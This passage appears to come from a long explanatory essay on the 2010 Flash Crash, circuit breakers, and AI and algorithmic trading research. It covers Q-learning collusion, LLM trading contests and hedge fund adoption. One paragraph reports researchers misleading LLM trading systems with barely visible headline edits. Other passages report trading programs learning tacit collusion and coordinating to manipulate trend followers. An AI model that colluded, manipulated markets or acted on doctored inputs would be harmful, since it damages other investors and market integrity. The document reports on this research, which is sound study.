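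High-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, behaved statistically almost the same as usual while prices fell on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues found this by comparing how these traders' holdings changed from second to second that day with how they changed on the three previous days. On the previous days, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by its smallest step than in a second when it stayed the same, while market makers sold about 14 more. So high-frequency traders traded in the direction of the price, and market makers bought as it fell.

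Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. On an ordinary day, a fast trader often buys the last few contracts available at a price just before it rises, or sells to the last few buyers just before it falls. This makes the price move a few milliseconds earlier. When nearly everyone is selling, the same practice uses up the remaining buyers faster and makes market makers more reluctant to stay in the market.

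The comparison is good evidence that fast traders didn't suddenly panic. It doesn't show that the market would have crashed without them, since their normal behaviour could have been dangerous all along, with the danger becoming visible only when a large enough order arrived. Other researchers can hardly check the results because the records are confidential and the CFTC ended academic access to them after the early findings came out.

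Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, blame the crash on a breakdown of arbitrage between markets. Someone who sells a large number of E-minis in Chicago normally reaches buyers in New York too, because arbitrageurs connect the two markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in Chicago. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, presents evidence that prices for the same asset drifted unusually far apart across exchanges seconds before they collapsed. This happened in the E-mini, the matching New York fund, and the 31 index stocks that fell furthest.

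INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen's summary, adds that the shares in which arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash. When the gap was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for the fund. The fund company sold mostly after arbitrage broke down, at these poor prices, and Yueshen estimates that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million as a result.

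The order of events supports their explanation, but the same stress might have driven away arbitrageurs first and everyone else a few seconds later. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Their account is also consistent with the large order playing a part, because a sale that markets across the country could have absorbed together may be too much for one exchange.

In 2015 American prosecutors added a fourth explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London. Sarao had been spoofing, or posting orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders believe that many people wanted to sell. On the day of the crash his false orders were at times worth about $200 million and made up more than a fifth of all visible offers to sell E-minis. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud.

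It is much less clear that he caused the crash. He switched off his main program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar methods on many days when nothing unusual happened. His orders may have made buyers more cautious. But the fund company's order was real, exceptionally large and still active when prices hit bottom, so it is a better candidate for the trigger. Yueshen nevertheless says the true cause is still unknown, which is reasonable for a one-time event with several possible causes at once.

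### What trading pauses changed

A five-second pause in trading was enough to end the fall in the E-mini. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommend more short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading. During a pause, nobody gains by selling a moment before everyone else, and buyers have time to notice that prices are low.

Later in May 2010, the SEC told Congress about plans for such pauses, known as circuit breakers, in individual shares. Under the system that followed, large companies' shares normally can't trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

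The system's hardest early test came on 24 August 2015, when shares fell sharply at the opening after bad news from China and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The limits prevented a repeat of the penny trades but caused a different problem. A fund that follows the S&P 500 normally trades at about the value of the shares it holds, because arbitrageurs trade one against the other. With trading in many shares delayed or paused, arbitrageurs couldn't work out what some funds were worth or protect themselves while buying them. One large S&P 500 fund briefly fell by about a quarter, although the index was down only a little over 5 per cent.

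So the pauses stopped some chains of selling but also interrupted some of the arbitrage that would have corrected prices. Exchanges have since changed how they restart trading after a pause. Pausing the whole market at once avoids the problem with arbitrage, but it also stops people who have good reasons to trade.

### Who could profit from a crash

Someone who bought one E-mini at the bottom and sold it 23 minutes later would have made about $3,200. The buyer would have had to act within seconds, without knowing whether bad news would soon emerge to explain the fall. Anyone who bought after every sudden fall would sometimes be buying from people who knew more.

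Traders in individual shares also risked having their trades cancelled. Suppose a share that was worth $40 at 2:40 is trading for $10. An arbitrageur buys it, sells it for $38 a few minutes later, and appears to have made $28. That evening the exchange cancels the purchase, which was 75 per cent below the earlier price, but lets the sale stand. The arbitrageur now has to deliver a share it doesn't own, so it buys one for $40 and loses $2. In comments published by the CFTC, the joint committee that advised the regulators warned that fast traders withdraw when they are uncertain, and that unclear rules on cancelling trades make the uncertainty worse.

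A trader could also try to sell before the crash. Menkveld compares the gaps between exchanges to the canary that miners used to detect gas. But even if an alarm goes off before nearly every crash, selling at every alarm can lose money if it also goes off at other times. For example, if there is one crash in 1,000 trading days, an alarm might catch nine crashes out of ten but also sound on a tenth of ordinary days. If a trader who sells at each alarm makes 5 per cent in a crash and loses 0.05 per cent on a false alarm, the expected gain from crashes over 1,000 days is 4.5 per cent, while about 100 false alarms cost 5 per cent. With half as many false alarms, the same strategy would make about 2 per cent.

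A flash crash is therefore exploitable in principle, but perhaps not by anyone who was trading in 2010. The profit would have been large. Yueshen estimates that one seller lost more in that half hour than Budish and his colleagues thought traders could make in a year by sniping between the E-mini and its matching fund.

The two ways of profiting have opposite effects on the flaw. Someone who keeps money ready to buy during sudden falls makes those falls smaller, just as a trader who buys an underpriced share raises its price. Someone who sells at the first sign of trouble makes the fall deeper and may set off a crash that would not otherwise have happened. More competition among these sellers makes the market more fragile, because each wants to sell before the rest.

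Someone who causes a crash can predict it without being better at forecasting than other traders. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. American shares fell about 1 per cent within minutes and recovered once people learned that the report was false. Anyone who knew about the message in advance could have profited, illegally, by selling beforehand and buying back before prices recovered.

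### Programs that learn to hold back

In the crash, traders acted against each other so quickly that they used up the market's buyers. Traders may also do the opposite and stop competing. In the earlier price-gap example, each of nine traders earns $10 if they compete and about $28 if they all hold back, but one who cheats while the others hold back earns about $77. If they meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can still deter cheating.

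Suppose each trader holds back until someone cheats, and after that they all compete forever. Let δ be how much a trader values a dollar from the next round relative to a dollar now. Holding back is better than cheating if

28/(1 − δ) ≥ 77 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least about 0.74. For n traders in this example, the condition is

δ ≥ (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

That comes to 0.53 for two traders and 0.96 for ninety-nine. Collusion is harder to sustain with more traders, but programs that trade every few seconds have almost no reason to prefer this round's profit to the next one's, so even ninety-nine could meet the condition. Detecting cheating is harder for them, because they see only the price, and outsiders' trades move the price too.

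Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether programs could learn such behaviour without being told to. In simulations first published in 2023, their traders privately know something about an asset's value and have to choose how much to buy or sell. They use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Each program keeps a table with a score Q for every order size in every situation. After a trade it updates the score:

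new Q = (1 − w) × old Q + w × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The number w sets how much one result counts. At first the program often tries orders at random, and later it more often chooses the order with the highest score. Nobody tells it that it has rivals, and the programs can't send each other messages.

The programs nevertheless learned to trade less than competitors would and made higher profits. This is tacit collusion, or holding back from competition without an agreement. Prices also became less informative because informed traders' orders reflected less of their information.

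*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) summarises the two ways Dou and his colleagues' programs learned to collude. In the first, a program holds back while prices look normal and trades aggressively after a price that suggests someone else has traded too much. This is the threat in the calculation above, except that the programs discover it by trial and error. It works best when outsiders' trades don't move the price much, because otherwise the programs would keep punishing one another for price moves that outsiders caused.

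The second route needs no threat and works even in a noisy market. Large orders have more variable results than small ones. Say a large order earns $77 on average, but luck typically moves the result by $200 in either direction, while a small order reliably earns $28. If a program tries the large order once and uses that result as its estimate, there is about a 40 per cent chance that it will rate the large order below the small one. It then stops placing large orders, so it gets no further results to correct the estimate. After a lucky result, the program keeps placing large orders, and later results correct its overestimate. Only the underestimates persist, so over time the programs become too cautious.

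Whether the second route counts as collusion is partly a matter of definition, because no program is responding to what its rivals do. The difference between the routes matters more to anyone trying to prevent them. Regulators enforcing competition law usually look for an agreement, and neither route involves one. They could at least look for retaliation in the first route, but in the second they would find only several programs that had learned badly in the same way.

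A newcomer would also find the two cases different from a normal market. If the nine traders hold back and leave a gap of 5 cents, a tenth who sees it can trade 2,500 shares and make $62.50. If the nine had competed, the tenth would have found a gap of 1 cent and made at most a few dollars. Collusion among existing traders therefore makes a market more exploitable for any outsider with the same information, and the collusion may collapse when such a trader arrives.

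### Programs that disturb one another's learning

Gufler and colleagues asked whether programs would still fall short of ideal competition if they couldn't collude. They used a more flexible method, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the size of a position directly instead of looking it up in a table. They based their simulated market on data for ten American shares, so that returns were partly predictable and large trades moved prices. Each program had access to public information about a share and its price but could not base its decisions on past trades, so it had no way to punish a rival.

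They compared the programs with ideal traders who understood the market perfectly. Like the ideal traders, the programs bought more when returns looked better and traded a smaller share of their money when they had enough of it to move the price. They also made prices more accurate than they would have been without such traders. But as the programs' number or total wealth grew, they fell further behind the ideal. They reduced their positions too little when they became richer and increased them too much when they had more competitors. Prices remained more predictable than they should have been and moved more in response to temporary changes in supply.

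The cause was the programs' experiments, the occasional random trades they make in order to learn. These trades move the price, and other programs can't tell such a movement from an effect of their own orders or from ordinary market noise. If each rival's experiments add a tenth as much variance as the market already has, ten rivals double the variance, and a program needs twice as many trades to learn equally well. Gufler and colleagues call this a learning externality because each program's experiments slow the others' learning.

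Prices were inaccurate for opposite reasons in the two sets of simulations. Dou's programs hold back from trading as much as they should, while the programs in a crowded market sometimes trade too aggressively because they misjudge their effect on prices. Both results suggest that more searchers, or cleverer ones, don't automatically bring prices close to those under ideal competition. The second result also means that a program tested alone on old data may perform worse once other learning programs trade in the same market.

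### Manipulating trend followers

Dou and Goldstein have since found that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Knowledge at Wharton reported the finding in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), published in October.

The basic scheme is older than AI. Speculators buy a share until its price rises, trend followers notice and buy too, and the speculators sell to them at a higher price. To see when this pays, let the speculators buy q shares and raise the price by λq, as in the manipulation example. Suppose trend followers then buy f shares for every cent that the price has risen, or fλq in total. If the speculators pay the full higher price and push it back down by λq when they sell, their profit is

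λq²(λf − 1).

The speculators profit only if λf is greater than 1, meaning the followers buy more shares than the speculators did. Otherwise the speculators lose more to their own price impact than they gain from the followers.

Coordination matters because each speculator wants to sell slightly before the others. If one sells early, the price may fall before the trend followers have bought enough. Speculators who have learned to hold back can wait for a larger rise, which takes the share price further from its true value before it falls. Someone who recognised the scheme could bet on the fall but, like Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs, would first have to withstand losses while the price rose.

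### What the simulations leave out

All these results come from artificial markets. In Gufler and colleagues' experiments, each program invests for one period at a time and chooses between a single share and a safe asset. Total dividends grow at a steady rate, partly to make learning easier. Real traders hold many assets, have limits on their losses, and face news unlike any they have seen before.

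Dou's programs choose from a limited set of order sizes. Gufler and colleagues point out that this can distort what a program learns when the best choice varies continuously. But they also cite other evidence that learning traders can compete badly. In work by Colliard and co-authors, Q-learning market makers failed to reach competitive prices because their rewards were noisy and they didn't experiment enough.

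The most important thing the simulations leave out is probably competition from new traders. In the simulations, a fixed group of similar programs trades for a very long time, while a real market is open to human traders and to firms that use different methods. If a few programs were visibly making easy money, other firms would try to join in, but they could do so only if they could see the same mispricing. The longer only a few traders know about a mispricing, the more time they have to learn to share the profit.

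The simulations also train every program through live trading. A firm would be reluctant to let a program lose real money for thousands of rounds, so it would train the program on past data first. That might prevent some of the overcautious learning, but it could also make different firms' programs more alike, because they would have learned from the same history.

### Warnings about AI agents

Central bankers worry most about this kind of similarity. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June speech *Agents of change* that AI agents responding to the same triggers in similar ways could make prices more volatile in a crisis. She said the danger would grow if the agents drifted from their original goals. She suggested guardrails for such agents, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across a whole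 market.

Firms that run the same program may all try to sell at the same moment, but agents don't have to be identical to create a large imbalance between purchases and sales. Suppose 100 agents each buy or sell 1,000 shares, and each is equally likely to do either. If they decide independently, their trades mostly cancel, and the typical imbalance is about 10,000 shares. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents' decisions raises it to about 33,000. If they all decide alike, it is 100,000.

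The Bank is studying how this could happen. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes a letter to Parliament in which the Bank rejected a committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden's speech mentions joint simulations with the Bundesbank and the BIS, an international organisation of central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design make herding more likely. She also suggests that an agent's objectives could include public policy aims. That would be hard to arrange for a trading firm, since an agent that stayed in a falling market for everyone's benefit might lose its owner a lot of money.

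Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has spoken about these risks since at least 2024, when he gave a speech on AI and financial stability (Hall, *Monsters in the deep?*, 2024). In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because the first was about how firms were using AI then and the second is about what AI might do. In November 2026 the whole committee also examined the risk from agents reacting to similar information (Business Quarter,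 *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

None of these warnings attributes a real crash to AI agents. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes harm that could plausibly happen. The Bank of England (2026) wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

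Simple programs were enough for the crash of 2010. The fund company's program followed one fixed instruction about volume and did not learn. If learning agents contribute to a crash, investigators may struggle to prove it, because trading records show which account placed an order but not how the program chose it. Prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao, even though all his false orders were in the exchange's own records.

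## Do more capable AI traders find flaws that others missed?

At least one group of people seems to have beaten heavily searched markets for decades. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. If a fund run without skill has an even chance of making money in any one year, its chance of 31 profitable years in a row is about one in 2 billion. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, even allowing for the thousands of other funds that could have become famous instead. The figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, and outsiders can't audit them.

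Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, concluded that there was "no adequate rational market explanation" for these returns. Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, replied that this conclusion reflects Cornell's thinking more than it reflects the fund. The returns are much less puzzling if Renaissance, like the tenth trader in the price-gap example, could see mispricings that its rivals couldn't.

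Medallion also had to stay small. Cornell calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have become nearly $400 million by 2018, but nobody could have earned that. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* notes that the fund closed to outsiders long ago and seems to pay out large sums each year to keep its size constant. A fund that started with $10 billion and reinvested a return of 66 per cent a year would have about $1.6 trillion after ten years. Its own orders would have used up the mispricings well before then. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports that Cornell called the returns of Renaissance's funds for outsiders "relatively mundane".

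Zuckerman credits cheap borrowing, trades that are neither very fast nor very slow, and the willingness to cap the fund. These explain how Renaissance made the most of the mispricings it found, but not what those mispricings were. Medallion's record is strong evidence that a better searcher can find profitable flaws that thousands of rivals miss. But it is little help in estimating how likely the next capable searcher is to succeed, because books are rarely written about equally clever firms that found nothing.

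### An AI analyst with thirty years of old data

Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues wanted to know how much money fund managers lose by not fully using public information. They built an "AI analyst" and ran it on about 3,300 American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020 (Walsh, 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*).

1. The program learned from earlier data, starting in 1980, how 170 public variables related to later share returns.
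2. Each quarter, it sorted shares into ten groups by expected return.
3. It went through a fund's real holdings and swapped weak shares for similar ones that it expected to do better. It sold the worst holdings and put the money into an index fund.
4. After recording the quarter's return, the researchers reset the portfolio to what the managers really held.

CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) adds that the program was a random forest, retrained every year. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts companies by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether trading volume is above a certain level.

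The managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst added $17.1 million a quarter per fund and did better than 93 per cent of the managers. DeHaan and his colleagues suspected a mistake and spent a year looking for one, but found none.

The program avoided the most obvious kind of hindsight because it learned only from data that already existed at the time of each trade. But people chose the method and the 170 variables decades later, when they knew which patterns had interested researchers since 1990. Random forests date from 2001. As in any backtest, other traders couldn't react to the simulated trades. The program changed about half of its holdings every quarter, which is a lot for a large fund to trade unnoticed.

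The AI trader relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and trading volume. DeHaan thinks managers missed the profits because public information is expensive to process, and that any firm could have done the same work before AI by hiring enough quantitative analysts. This explanation fits Grossman and Stiglitz's theory, but the amounts are hard to reconcile with it. An extra $17.1 million a quarter is about $68 million a year, and a fund could have employed a hundred analysts at $300,000 each for less than half of that. Either the work was much harder than this estimate assumes, or much of the gain wasn't available in practice.

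A thirty-year average can also hide a decline. Chen and Velikov found that profits from published anomalies almost vanished after 2005. Suzie Noh, one of deHaan's co-authors, expects that much of the AI analyst's advantage would disappear if every investor used it.

### Language models with real money

Hindsight is a worse problem for language models. A random forest trained on data up to 1995 contains no information about 1996, but a language model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has been trained on text about the crash. Many start-ups and individuals now test language models in live markets for this reason, according to Business Standard.

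In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, eight AI models traded American technology shares from 20 November to 3 December 2025. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, lists them as Grok 4.20, Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3 Max. Each model had $10,000 for each of four competitions with different instructions, such as to trade defensively or to borrow heavily.

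Eight AI models together lost about a third of their capital across four trading competitions, and only 6 of their 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 made money in all four competitions and gained 12 per cent on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, so the other seven models had only two profitable results out of 28.

Many of the models traded too much. In the competition that showed each model how its rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. At $5 a trade, or 0.05 per cent of a $10,000 position, Grok's trades would have cost $790 and Qwen's $7,090. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that language models are good at research and at choosing tools but don't correctly weight the many influences on a share price.

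Six models traded cryptocurrencies in an earlier season, which ended on 3 November 2025. The table combines the final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* with the rankings of the same companies' models a month later.

| Model in the first season | Final balance, from $10,000 | Place in the next season |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | Below third |
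| DeepSeek | $10,489 | Below third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | Below third |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | Third, with Gemini 3 Pro |
| Grok | $4,208 | First, with Grok 4.20 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | Second, with GPT-5.1 |

The bottom three companies in the first season took the top three places in the second. All three had entered newer models, so greater capability may have helped. But the two seasons used different markets, and this result would happen by chance once in 56 contests on average, which isn't rare enough to mean much for a pattern that nobody predicted.

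Two weeks is far too short to identify a good trader. A portfolio with a volatility of 40 per cent a year typically moves about 8 per cent in two weeks by chance. A trader whose skill was worth 1 per cent every two weeks, or about 30 per cent a year, would need nearly ten years of such contests to show it statistically. An average loss of a third is too large to be ordinary noise, but the ranking of the models could easily be luck. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such arenas and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two.

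These results are now old by the standards of AI. In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a season in which the models could search the web, think for longer and use more data. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review from late November, still covers only two seasons, so the strongest models of autumn 2026 had apparently not yet competed in Alpha Arena. In November, St. Clair (2026) also interviewed professional traders for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. They expected to keep their jobs for a while, though they aren't neutral judges.

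Public contests are also unlikely to reveal an AI trader that works, because anyone who had built an AI version of Medallion would gain nothing by entering it in Alpha Arena. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading bot with a lasting edge. He expects that once such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

### Right about the direction and wrong about the bet

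Language models do better on narrower tasks. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asks ten models to predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates, and ChatGPT got 68 per cent right for the last quarter of 2025. But if, say, 65 per cent of the estimates went up, someone who always guessed "up" would have done nearly as well. Intelligent Alpha also runs a fund that uses language models, so it benefits if people think the models are good at this.

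The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a test by the investment firm Elm Partners. Four models read *Wall Street Journal* front pages a day early, so to speak, and bet on American shares and government bonds in a simulation. Claude and ChatGPT predicted the direction about as well as elite human traders, who are right only a little more than half the time. But all four models bet far too much. Their returns had a volatility of 20 to 40 per cent, while the recommended range was roughly 7 to 15 per cent. (If the front pages were old enough, the models may also have remembered what happened next.)

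Betting too much can turn a real advantage into nothing. For a trader with Sharpe ratio S who takes on volatility σ, wealth grows faster than the risk-free rate by approximately

Sσ − σ²/2.

With a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, a trader who takes 10 per cent volatility gains 1.5 per cent a year, and one who takes 20 per cent gains 2 per cent. At 40 per cent, the trader gains nothing, because large losses cancel the profits from correct forecasts. A poor result in a trading contest can therefore come from bad bet sizes as well as bad forecasts, and bet sizes are probably much easier to fix.

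An AI trader that reads the news can also create a flaw for others to exploit. Researchers at the University of Liechtenstein built ten trading systems from language models, all of which made money over 14 months. They then altered news headlines in ways that people would barely notice, for example by replacing letters with nearly identical characters. The changes misled every system. In the worst case, false news about one company on one day reduced a system's total return by about 18 percentage points.

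### Hedge funds that already use AI

Hedge funds offer longer records than contests. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, identified American hedge funds that describe their strategies as using AI to predict prices and generate trades. Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 per cent a month, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). Since then, their lead has been statistically indistinguishable from zero, even among the earliest adopters.

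Because better firms may have been more likely to adopt AI, Chen and colleagues compared AI funds with other funds run by the same firm. The AI funds earned about 0.35 per cent a month more, so AI probably helped for a while. But AI-driven funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, and most of the record predates modern language models.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) compares how returns changed after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 at hedge funds that adopted generative AI and at funds that didn't. It finds that adopters earned 1.8 to 3.5 per cent a year more. The gain came from funds with AI talent, while smaller and younger funds saw no significant gain. Adopters may also have been improving in other ways. If the effect is real, language models were already helping skilled investors find profits when the models would have lost money on their own.

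### Explaining a price move and profiting from it

Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, avoid hindsight by testing AI systems on company earnings announcements as they happen. They give each system the information available at the time, including the text of the announcement, and measure how well it explains the share price movement around the announcement. The best AI systems explain nearly 20 per cent of the variation in these returns, compared with about 8 per cent for standard methods.

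That is a big relative improvement, but it leaves most of the movement unexplained. If announcements typically move prices by 8 per cent in either direction, the standard methods would miss by about 7.7 percentage points and the best AI systems by about 7.2.

The result also doesn't mean anyone could have made money. Suppose a company announces excellent profits and its share price jumps from $100 to $110 within a second. A system that reads the announcement and concludes that the share should rise 10 per cent has explained the move, but it can only buy at $110. The efficient market hypothesis allows new information to explain returns completely.

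A prediction would need to explain far less than that to be successful. The trader in the earlier example who was right 51 per cent of the time could make money steadily with forecasts that explained only 0.04 per cent of the variation in results. In the same example, a system that explained 20 per cent in advance would be right about 72 per cent of the time and would soon make its owner very rich.

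Better explanations could still lead to profits. If investors take an hour to digest a conference call and a program takes a few seconds, the program may be able to buy before the price has fully adjusted. A system could also look for prices that moved less than it expected. But if a share rises 3 per cent when the system expected 8, investors may have made a mistake, or they may know something that the system doesn't. The test is whether such shares rise later, and by enough to cover trading costs.

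### What a program can learn from prices alone

In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) use a theoretical model to study when AI traders would beat people. Each human trader in the model has a private estimate of an asset's value, while the AI traders see only its price. The AI traders use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the collusion simulations, but each is too small to affect prices alone. Dou and colleagues prove that the AI traders end up trading as a perfectly rational person without private information would.

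The human traders in the model differ in sophistication. The least sophisticated use their own estimates correctly but don't realise that the price contains information about everyone else's. The model shows how an AI can beat these traders in the special case where all the humans are of this kind and there are too few AI traders to move the price.

Suppose an asset's value typically differs from its usual level by $10, and each human's estimate of it is typically off by $10 too. Each person sensibly adjusts only halfway from the usual level toward their own estimate. If the asset is worth $10 more than usual, the average estimate is correct, but the price rises by only $5. An AI that has watched many such rises learns that the price usually hasn't risen enough, so it buys without knowing anything about the asset. The humans buy and sell partly because of errors in their own estimates.

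More generally, let κ be how far people trust their estimates, from 0 to 1, and let N be the typical price movement, in dollars, that noise traders cause. In this special case, the AI earns more than the humans if

κ(1 − κ) × 10² > N².

The left side is largest when κ is 1/2 and small when people's estimates are very good or very bad. The table shows average profits when N is $4 and trading x shares costs x²/2 dollars.

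| Typical error in a human's estimate | Human's profit | AI's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $6.15 | $0.70 |
| $10 | −$4.50 | $0.99 |
| $50 | $6.15 | $4.69 |

When the estimates are good, the price is already close to the true value apart from noise, and the humans know better than the AI which movements are noise. When the estimates are bad, the price contains too little information for the AI to learn from. Dou and colleagues describe the range in which the AI wins as narrow, but its width depends on how noisy the market is. Here the AI wins when errors are between $5 and $20. If noise moves the price by only $1, that range widens to between about $1 and $99, and if noise moves the price by more than $5, the AI never wins.

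In the model, the most sophisticated humans always beat the AI because they can learn from the price as well as from their own estimates. They also trade less aggressively to avoid revealing what they know. As more AI traders join, they all learn the same strategy, and each one's profit falls towards zero.

The conclusion that the best humans win follows almost directly from the assumption that the AI has no better information than they do. The theorem wouldn't apply to an AI that had information of its own, for example from reading every company filing or counting cars in satellite photographs. The model is more useful as a warning about training. A program that learned to buy after price rises in a market of unsophisticated traders would overpay once those traders began watching prices too.

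### Forecasting outside finance

Forecasting tournaments and betting markets also test whether AI systems can find things that people miss. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mentions someone whose AI had already made the easy profits on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and says other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the price-gap example.

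Accurate forecasts don't always make money, as a reader who works in high-frequency trading pointed out in the comments. Suppose the best offer to buy a contract that pays $1 is 20 cents, the best offer to sell it is 80 cents, and an AI correctly puts the chance of a payout at 40 per cent. The AI would lose an average of 40 cents by buying or 20 cents by selling. It could post better offers of its own, but fees and lost interest on the money it ties up may exceed what it earns from trading.

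A tournament would reward the same forecast. Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. When the true chance is 40 per cent, a forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.24 on average, and a forecast halfway between the two offers scores 0.25. An AI could therefore beat the best human forecasters in tournaments for years and still find few mispricings worth trading on.

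AI models have done badly at betting on football so far. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka bahiste çuvalladı* describes a 2026 test on the English Premier League in which Claude Opus 4.6 did best, losing 11 per cent on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 34 per cent on its first attempt and lost everything on its second. Grok 4.20, which had won Alpha Arena a few months earlier, went bankrupt. Bookmakers build a profit into their odds, so even a model that forecasts as well as they do will lose money.

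### Does AI remove mispricings faster?

If AI systems find mispricings and compete over them, each one should last for less time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, put a number on this. They define the half-life of a trading signal, or predictive pattern, as the time it takes to lose half of its excess return. Their formula is

h = ln 2/(θ + δ),

where θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade anyway and δ is the extra rate due to AI. With θ at 0.012, the half-life without AI is about 58 months. Meng and Chen say that it has now fallen to about 18 months.

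In Meng and Chen's theory, δ should rise with the number of investors using AI, how similar their signals are and how aggressively they trade. But their calibration summary lists the 18-month half-life as an input, and they work backwards from it to a δ of about 0.027 without measuring these factors. They attribute the 18 months to the decay of new patterns between 2020 and 2024, but don't name a study that measured it. The longer half-life comes from McLean and Pontiff, who estimated the average fall in returns after publication, not a half-life.

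News coverage has made the evidence seem stronger than it is. Meng and Chen used the statistical properties of 99.5 million reported institutional holdings to set up a simulation, in which portfolios became 42 per cent more similar. The hedge fund returns in their paper are simulated too. The Straits Times reported instead that they had studied institutional holdings and found that portfolios had become more similar. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they haven't shown that AI causes signals to decay.

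The formula has a deeper problem, because a shorter half-life needn't make a strategy worthless after a few years. In the model, new mispricings of each type keep appearing and traders correct them at the rate θ + δ, so a shorter half-life means that each mispricing disappears sooner. In the speed races between Chicago and New York, for example, each opportunity became much briefer but stayed about as profitable. Meng and Chen's own equations imply that the profit from a signal settles at a lower level, which with their numbers is about 31 per cent of what it was before AI.

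They also assume that AI investors receive similar signals, and the evidence on this is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that the returns of pairs of AI-driven hedge funds had an average correlation of only 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy, which suggests that the AI funds were trading on different things. But an August 2025 version of their paper, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, had reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds did. Because the finding reversed within a year, it is weak support for either side.

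The same hedge fund data give a rough idea of how quickly an AI advantage has faded. The AI funds' lead of about 0.5 per cent a month shrank by about 0.06 percentage points a year, so half of it would have disappeared in around four years. A fund can replace signals that stop working, so individual signals may have faded much faster than the lead did.
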